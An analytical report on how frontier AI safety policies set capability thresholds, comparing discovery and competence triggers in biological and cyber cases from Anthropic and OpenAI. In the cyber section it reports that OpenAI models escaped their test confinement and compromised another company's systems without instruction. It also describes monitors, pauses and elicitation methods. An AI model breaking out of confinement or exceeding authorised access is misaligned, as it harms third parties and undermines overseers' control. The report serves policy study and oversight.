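# Paradigm-shifting discovery or routine competence as the trigger in frontier AI safety policies

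## What capability thresholds are and the two ways to set them

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules linking what its most advanced AI models can do to the safeguards it will apply. These safeguards include filters on what users may ask, limits on who gets access, monitoring, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere) and, at the extreme, a pause in development. Most companies build their policy around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply.

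Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) cautioned that implementation can be mixed. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document showing how its practices fit that act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

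A company writing a capability threshold has to decide which ability should trigger it. One option is discovery, the ability to produce something no expert has produced and, at the extreme, something that changes how a whole field thinks. The other is routine competence, the ability to do an expert's ordinary work reliably from start to finish. A model can have either ability without the other, so the choice affects when safeguards start.

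### From a threat to a safeguard

A threshold begins with a threat scenario, a concrete account of how a model could contribute to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, construct these scenarios. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the help a model might give, or start from what a model can do and work forward to possible harm. The policies exclude many bad outcomes. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or beyond remedy, and OpenAI must be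 able to measure the capability.

The company derives the threshold from the scenario. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to bring about the harm. If the scenario is a person with some scientific training but no weapons experience making a known pathogen, the threshold would be the ability to give that person substantial uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

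Uplift depends on the baseline it is measured against, and companies choose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has used a fixed baseline of 2023, while Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with whatever is available now. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little to the last one to cross a threshold, but the total uplift keeps growing.

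OpenAI then evaluates the model, starting with automated tests. It chooses in advance a score on these tests that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages of the work, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI can then confirm or correct the scores with slower and more expensive evidence, such as human experts trying to get dangerous help from the model or studies in a real laboratory.

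Any such test can underestimate a model. Testers use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software the company has, and still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This caution seems justified, because Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers collect N answers to the same question and keep the best.

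The company then makes a determination, a formal judgment on whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Leadership considers test scores, but they don't settle the decision, partly because a company can apply either of two standards. It can look for proof that the model is above the threshold and carry on if it finds none, or it can rule the threshold out by showing evidence that the model is below it. Ruling a threshold out is much harder, because a capable model may still fail a test if the elicitation is poor or the exercise is badly chosen. Anthropic adopted this stricter standard in October 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that confidently ruling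 out one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

Google partly addresses this problem by setting alert thresholds slightly below the real ones. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach the real one before the next full assessment, so the company examines it more closely and prepares a response.

OpenAI has two levels of threshold, which determine when safeguards are required. At the lower one, High, adequate safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, they must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. These rules are in use. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its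 Critical threshold for hacking.

A well-chosen threshold makes clear when a company must respond, but not always which measures it must take. OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, subject to conditions that include announcing the change publicly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two sets of measures for each threshold. The company plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but states that it cannot commit to it on its own.

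### What a threshold can measure

Capability is one of several quantities a company could use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four types:

- A compute threshold is a stated amount of computation used to train a model.
- A capability threshold is a stated ability that could make a model unacceptably dangerous if nobody added safeguards.
- An outcome threshold is a result that must not happen, together with the scenarios through which a model could uniquely help to cause it.
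- A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself.

Everyone ultimately cares about risk, and aviation regulators set limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have decades of accident records, while AI developers have almost none and face adversaries who adapt. Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to risk, since better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. The Forum presents capability thresholds as the practical compromise, and they are the most common type, but they leave out much about how people will use the model.

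### Competence, discovery and rate

Setting a capability threshold also involves deciding what kind of performance counts as having the capability, a choice the Forum's classification does not cover.

A competence trigger fires when a model can reliably do the work of a stated kind of trained person, so the relevant measure is typical performance over a whole job. Reliability is harder to achieve on long jobs. If a job has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result, then the chance of finishing correctly is *p* to the power *n*. For a fifty-step job, that chance is about 8% if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, about 61% at 99%, and about 95% at 99.9%. The chance is higher when a model notices and repairs its own mistakes, but testers still need to look at many complete jobs, because the best single run is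 weak evidence of reliability.

A discovery trigger fires when a model can produce something new that experts had not produced, so the best result in many attempts is what matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and more than a 99% chance in five thousand. The failures cost money and little else, provided someone can pick out the success. That is easy on a checkable task, one whose result can be confirmed quickly and objectively, such as a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. On other tasks, a good answer may go unrecognised among thousands of bad ones.

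The same model could have both sets of numbers. It would fail about twelve out of thirteen fifty-step jobs but would almost certainly make its discovery if given enough attempts. A dependable model that cannot produce new results would complete most of the jobs but never make the discovery, however many attempts it had.

Which of these statistics matters for safety depends on the threat scenario. Someone looking for a single unknown flaw in a program can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once, whereas someone following a long laboratory procedure needs every stage to work and may be unable to tell which of several suggested protocols is the good one. For the same reason, best-of-N elicitation is a fair test of discovery on checkable tasks, but it overstates the competence a user would get unless the user can also recognise the best answer.

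A rate trigger fires when AI speeds up AI progress by a stated factor. It depends on an outcome for the field, or for one company's share of it, so no test of a single model can settle whether it has been met. Anthropic illustrates a doubling by supposing that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before and become three times as efficient in using it, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Even a clear measurement of that gain would be only half the evidence, because attributing the speedup to AI requires a comparison with a year in which AI had not helped, which nobody can observe. More staff and more computers also speed up research, and an assessor has to separate their effect from the model's.

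The triggers also differ in timing. A leading indicator appears before the dangerous state, and a lagging indicator appears only once that state has begun. A measured speed-up in AI research is a lagging indicator because the research is already going faster. Competence and discovery can be leading indicators if testers find the ability before people use it. Either an AI researcher of superhuman ability (leading) or a sustained fivefold speed-up (lagging) would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improving AI.

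### How new is new?

"Something new" covers a very wide range, so a discovery trigger is hard to apply until its wording narrows that range. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), drew a useful distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions. In his account, most research is normal science, in which scientists share a framework, or paradigm, that supplies both the puzzles they work on and the tools for solving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, certain stubborn puzzles, or anomalies, can destroy confidence in the framework, and a scientific revolution, or paradigm change, occurs if a rival then replaces it.

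Kuhn's contrast has two sides, but for thresholds it helps to separate three grades of novelty. Astronomy has examples of each.

The lowest grade of discovery is a new result by known methods. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the predicted spot. A new method is a larger step. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that the lines in a spectrum identify chemical elements. This left Newton's framework intact but let astronomers begin to work out what stars are made of, which had seemed out of reach.

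The highest grade is a new conceptual frame. Le Verrier also found that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's mechanics allows. He proposed another unseen planet, an approach that had worked before, but this time there was no such planet. Einstein's general relativity explained the drift in 1915, replacing Newton's account of what gravity is.

This last grade would make an awkward trigger. A paradigm change depends partly on a community of scientists abandoning one framework for another, which can take years. A company testing a model before release could perhaps recognise a striking new idea, but it could not know whether the field would adopt it. Read literally, a threshold of "paradigm-shifting discovery" would therefore lag far behind the discovery itself.

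### Reading a threshold sentence

Three invented sentences show what the definitions do in practice.

An example of a competence trigger is "The model can do the full job of a software engineer with three years' experience, making no more errors than the engineer would." It names a kind of worker, covers the whole job and sets a standard of reliability. A model could meet it without ever having an original idea, but writing one brilliant program would not be enough if the model botched the next ten.

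The threshold *"The model can find a flaw in widely used software that no specialist had found"* is a discovery trigger of the lowest grade. One confirmed success is enough to meet it, however many attempts came before, even if the model uses techniques that every specialist already knows.

The threshold "the model can replace a leading virologist" is ambiguous. Virologists spend most of their time planning experiments, checking data, reading and advising colleagues, so a tester could reasonably give the model a few hundred such tasks and look at its average score. But a virologist usually counts as leading because of a handful of discoveries, so another tester could ask for one result of that standard and ignore the rest. A model might pass one test and fail the other, and two honest assessors would then reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Whoever writes the threshold could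 prevent this by stating which part of the virologist's work the model must take over and how often it must succeed.

The term "paradigm-shifting" appears in none of the current thresholds of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, nor in the wordings on biological weapons, hacking and AI research that METR collected from across the industry. OpenAI uses the word "paradigm" in its framework only for methods of training models. The nearest equivalents are "novel" and "superhuman". Several companies apply "novel" to weapons, and OpenAI also applies it to cyberattack strategies. OpenAI uses "superhuman" to describe the AI researcher in its self-improvement threshold.

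Creating a novel pathogen or a novel strategy for attacking a network requires less than a Kuhnian revolution. A pathogen can be novel in the sense that matters for safety even if its makers used only standard techniques, and a novel attack strategy requires at most a new method. "Superhuman" is vaguer, because it could mean outdoing human scientists at their everyday work or at their discoveries.

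## Known and novel weapons in biological thresholds

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. They are the clearest case of a competence trigger alongside something like a discovery trigger. Most of the testing for these thresholds is biological.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. Specialists already know how to make these weapons, but people with only basic training lack that competence, so a model that supplies it is dangerous even if it never produces an original idea.

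Anthropic first applied the safeguards for this threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling the step "precautionary and provisional". A year after the release, Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether its newest model passed CB-1, and assumed that it did.

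The safeguards centre on classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, watches for misuse and protects the model's weights from theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run for eleven months, most of the safeguards' first year, on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

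For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of requests. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers are unlikely to defeat the filters or steal the model. That would probably mean security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

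### From helping experts to replacing them

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 definition between version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, and version 3.3, in May. A model originally met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors". Under the current wording, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts a team would otherwise need.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
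|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Significantly help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Substitute for scarce expertise, so that a team can complete the whole project |
| Who is using it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
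| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI of 2023, where the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |

The February wording was clearly too broad, because almost any useful tool helps an expert team. In April, while describing its tests of the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already met the definition just by making such people more productive. It said it would probably revise the policy, and did so on 26 May, two weeks before releasing a stronger model, Mythos 5.

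The revision lowered the required harm, since a weapon as bad as COVID-19 now counts, but raised the required ability. A model that let an expert team work twice as fast would arguably have met the February definition, but it meets the May definition only if the team could also manage without its top specialist.

The role of novelty has changed between versions. A still earlier version, reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds, concerned help to state weapons programmes, such as designing novel weapons or substantially speeding up existing processes. The February version used the word "novel" only in its title and relied on extreme harm to distinguish it from CB-1. The May version describes the development as novel, but the assessor has to decide whether the model can replace a person, which makes it a competence trigger set at the very top of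 a profession.

Anthropic's definition also has the same ambiguity as the invented threshold about a "leading virologist", because it doesn't specify how much of a specialist's originality, as opposed to dependable work, a model must supply. This mattered a good deal when the company applied the definition.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. He also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count, because an advance commitment is worth little otherwise. He allows that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, since nobody would write strict ones that could never be relaxed, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release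 is pending.

The change affected what meets the threshold. The Next Web reported that by August, Anthropic's position was that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Such uplift is very close to the February definition, apart from the scale of harm.

### OpenAI's levels and the industry's common ground

OpenAI also separates known from novel threats in its High and Critical levels. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat.

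A model becomes Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new member of the most dangerous class of biological agents recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also becomes Critical if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention, once someone has connected it to the right equipment. The first criterion is close to a discovery trigger. The second is a strict competence trigger, but it covers known regulated agents as well as novel ones, so a model could meet it without discovering anything.

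OpenAI's plan to halt development at Critical is stricter than Anthropic's plan for CB-2, which is mostly to widen the filters. OpenAI's threshold is also easier to meet in one respect, because the model only has to "enable" an expert, who could still be indispensable. A model that gave a gifted specialist the last missing piece of a new weapon might therefore be Critical for OpenAI but below CB-2 for Anthropic.

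Companies agree much more about novices than about experts. The Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six included some version of significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, the only kind of user on whom the Forum found full consensus. Amazon and Meta make the competence standard explicit. Amazon's threshold requires that a model enable a non-expert to succeed "reliably", and Meta's requires that it enable low- and moderate-skill actors to carry out complex laboratory work "consistently".

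Several of the companies also had thresholds for highly skilled users and novel weapons, but they ranked them differently. Microsoft's top level covered both significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon and helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one. OpenAI put these two dangers on different levels. The companies also agree less on the novice threshold than they appear to, since the Forum noted that nobody had defined "significant" and that companies had to use their own judgment. It also cautioned that information alone may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory.

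### Testing Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but still had to judge it against the February wording of CB-2. It read the threshold as requiring something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, so it tested for roughly what the later wording would specify.

More than a dozen specialists, in fields such as virology and biosecurity, tested a version of the model without its safeguards and scored its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights only a world-leading expert could provide. Anthropic decided in advance that a median of 2 would be a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability, and that CB-2 would require a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The median score was 2. Two biologists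 gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

The marks fit the two kinds of trigger fairly well. For known weapons, Anthropic looked at the typical expert's score, and for novel ones, at whether a minority had seen something exceptional. Two further trials followed the same pattern. In the first, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus, and graders checked it for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for those using an older model, Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group avoided about three-quarters of the fatal errors, but a protocol with the remaining errors would still fail.

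In the second trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. A single plan that graders found both credible and heavily dependent on the model would have been enough here, but they found none. The graders noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below CB-2 because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and telling good hypotheses from bad.

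### Mythos 5 near the border

The decision on Mythos 5 in June was much harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, put Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2. The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six teams planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists.

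Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if expertise made no difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it, but even equal performance would be worrying for a threshold about replacing specialists. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for the next version, Mythos 5.1. The specialists did marginally better, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs.

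Mythos 5 also did well on tasks with checkable results. In one test, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to use a small dataset to design biological sequences with high measured function. One of its eight attempts beat the best design from 57 skilled human participants.

In open-ended work, however, the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered novel. When it went beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate the promising ideas from the speculation. It also carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic cited weak idea generation and poor strategic judgment as the two most disqualifying limitations, and decided that the model did not cross CB-2.

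The first of these is a failure of discovery, and the second is a failure of competence, since a specialist who knowingly continued with a flawed plan would be of little use. Anthropic had reworded the threshold around replacing experts, but a shortage of new ideas was still one of its two main reasons for finding that the threshold had not been met. This is defensible if having such ideas is part of what makes those experts scarce. But the rewording left the discovery question inside the assessment, where outsiders are less able to see how much it affects the result.

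The wording may well have decided the outcome. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. It would have been hard to argue that this was not significant help.

The verdict had less practical effect than one might expect. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict frontier biological research, and began a programme to give vetted users access to the full capabilities. These measures are most of what its plan for CB-2 would have required. Anthropic did not adopt the stronger security it recommends to the industry, and it acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

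Anthropic's decision to act below the threshold inconvenienced ordinary users. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent people to an older model. The decision also left the public without a stated rule for when such measures apply. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) proposes to fill this gap by keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to a weapon a model has reduced. These levels seem a sensible way to describe what Anthropic did, and a company that adopted them would have to explain such decisions in advance.

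### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

By November Anthropic was using different exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. These figures can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, because the tasks were different.

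Most participants, 13 in the first exercise and 14 in the second, believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report, for this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. A model can evidently be essential to producing a plan that would not work, so time saved is weak evidence that it can replace an expert unless the result is also sound.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This matters for a discovery trigger because, when ideas cannot be checked quickly, a model that cannot tell its new ideas from its old ones leaves that task to the user. Only the scarce experts can do it.

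Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether they have risen far enough.

The objection is not entirely fair to the April tests, for which Anthropic named a score that would have signalled CB-2. It is stronger against the later tests. Anthropic described the crop exercise, its strongest evidence on Mythos 5, without saying what result would have crossed the threshold. When it reported the expert panel for Mythos 5.1, it gave the same 0-to-4 scale but left out the score that would have signalled CB-2.

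Anthropic answers this kind of complaint in general terms in its policy, writing that AI is developing too fast to give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. When it dropped prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss emerging risks or lead to too much caution. The argument has some merit, since several of its older tests no longer distinguish between new models. But a company can replace an outdated test and still name a passing mark for the new one before seeing the results, as Anthropic did in April.

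A numerical threshold would still require judgment, because Anthropic cannot build the designs to see whether they work and must rely on graders, who disagree. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but criticised the reliance on so few experts. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check the conclusion, although the company does this for other risks.

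Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually work out how to overcome the ways these models fail. He is not convinced that exercises like these would reveal this in advance, so a passing mark alone would not settle his worry.

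## Finding and exploiting software flaws in cyber thresholds

Novelty is easier to confirm in hacking than in biology. Testers can run an attack on a program in a laboratory to see whether it works, but they cannot build a new pathogen to test it. OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, includes attacks that use previously unknown flaws. In September 2026, the company concluded that a model had reached that level.

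### OpenAI's two cyber levels

Breaking into a computer through its software usually requires a flaw, or vulnerability, and an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw for something the owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. A hardened system has extra defences.

OpenAI gives two routes to each level, and a model needs only one of them.

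| Level | What the model can do | Skilled execution | Something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Yes | No |
| High | Automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help | Yes, on many systems | Yes, the flaws |
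| Critical | Devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Yes, from start to finish | Yes, the strategy |

OpenAI's High threshold is a competence trigger, because a model could reach it with techniques that every security professional knows. At this level, OpenAI is concerned about volume, since automation could multiply the attacks that people already carry out and give attackers an advantage over defenders.

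Both routes to Critical keep the competence requirement and add a discovery requirement. A model that found one brilliant zero-day but needed a person to turn it into an attack would not qualify. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce", so defenders cannot prepare for them as they would for a familiar attack.

### New flaws and old methods

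If a program sets aside memory for a hundred characters but never checks how many it receives, a longer input overwrites neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can choose the input so that the overwriting does something useful to them. Programmers have known about this mistake, called a buffer overflow, for decades, and an internet worm used one to spread in 1988. A model that finds an overflow everyone else had missed in a million lines of code has discovered something new to the world, but the type of flaw and the methods for finding and exploiting it could all come from a textbook.

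This is the lowest grade of discovery. The next would be a new class of flaw, such as Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018. They exploited the way processors save time by running instructions before it is clear they will be needed. Chip designers had thought this feature harmless and had to reconsider it.

Public evidence on AI models mostly concerns the lower grade. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of what was publicly known about Anthropic's Mythos models, reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. However, the model did not find any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

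A threshold on zero-days therefore doesn't require a conceptual advance, and it shouldn't. An unknown flaw in a hospital's records system is dangerous because nobody has fixed it, even if it belongs to an old and well-understood type.

It is somewhat unclear how much novelty OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. OpenAI's explanation of the threshold mentions "novel zero-days", but every zero-day is a previously unknown flaw, so "novel" is either redundant or refers to new kinds of flaw. If it refers to new kinds, a model could break into most of the world's critical software by ordinary methods and still not meet this description. The phrase "novel strategies" is harder to interpret. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried Mythos Preview, reported that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Assessors could disagree about whether such a combination is a novel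 strategy or competent use of a standard technique.

### Why GPT-5.6 stayed at High

OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes different kinds of tests for High and Critical. One test for High measured how often a model could break into a web application on a single attempt, to see whether it was consistent. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave the strongest model, Sol, a lot of computing power and let it pursue many lines of attack in parallel against browsers and other hardened software. A separate program checked any claimed success.

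Sol ran these campaigns for days and found credible flaws. It developed some of them into building blocks for an exploit but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgment about exploit development, such as which leads deserved more work, rather than to a narrow search.

However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol had already found and exploited high-impact zero-days in a widely used database system and a common mobile operating system. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, set Sol 197 challenges on current software and hardware, and it solved 19. Sol could therefore make the lowest grade of discovery while still below Critical, but it lacked the ability to complete attacks on well-defended targets.

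In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, completed it in two. If each step succeeded independently, the success rate per step would be about 99% for Sol and 95% for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

### The July dispute

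OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that two of the company's models, Sol and a stronger unreleased system, escaped their intended confinement during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, without instructions to target it.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project. He thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models at the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought so too and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. The company did not answer that question but promised a technical report after a review.

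Johnson conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to interpretation. The phrase might require a model to demonstrate the most serious kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the incident had involved one. The word "many" is also a difficulty, because a single break-in can prove that a model can find and use unknown flaws but is weak evidence that it could do so in many hardened systems. The incident was better evidence for the discovery part of the threshold than for the competence part.

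An earlier dispute had also concerned wording. In February, safety experts complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for hacking, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the level required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argued in July that the models in the new incident clearly had it.

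### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Astra was an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI started tightening controls without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

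By 1 September, OpenAI judged that it had that proof. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the threshold and describes assessments in which security experts tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into complete attacks. In the browser test, opening a single file let the attack run commands on the computer running the browser.

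The automated tests gave more ambiguous evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the material in training. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found two zero-days during the test.

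Both models had found zero-days. Their ratings differed mainly because Astra could also produce complete attacks on hardened targets. In practice, the wording about discovery mattered less than the ability to complete skilled work. OpenAI did not need Astra to succeed on every attempt, because a working exploit can be checked.

Outside tests support the higher rating but also show that Astra was far from mastery. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra found and exploited several more zero-days, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems and all of the hardest. Whether this amounts to success on "many" hardened critical systems is a matter of judgment, because OpenAI never gave a number for "many".

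The company also did not state by which of the two routes the model had reached Critical. Its evidence fits the first, on zero-days, much better than the second. Its description changed slightly, from finding "ways to exploit" unknown flaws on 1 September to finding "new ways to exploit them" in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September. The tests it described in that period show new flaws and working attacks, but they don't establish that the methods were new.

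### Pauses and new safety rules

OpenAI's response combined emergency measures after the July incident with the stricter treatment of Astra:

- In July, immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It readmitted the work case by case.
- On 7 August, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools.
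- On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted a large run under new security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed paused.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking abilities reserved at first for a small group of testers. Monitors could stop the model if it appeared to be acting without authorisation.
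- From 20 September to 1 October, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

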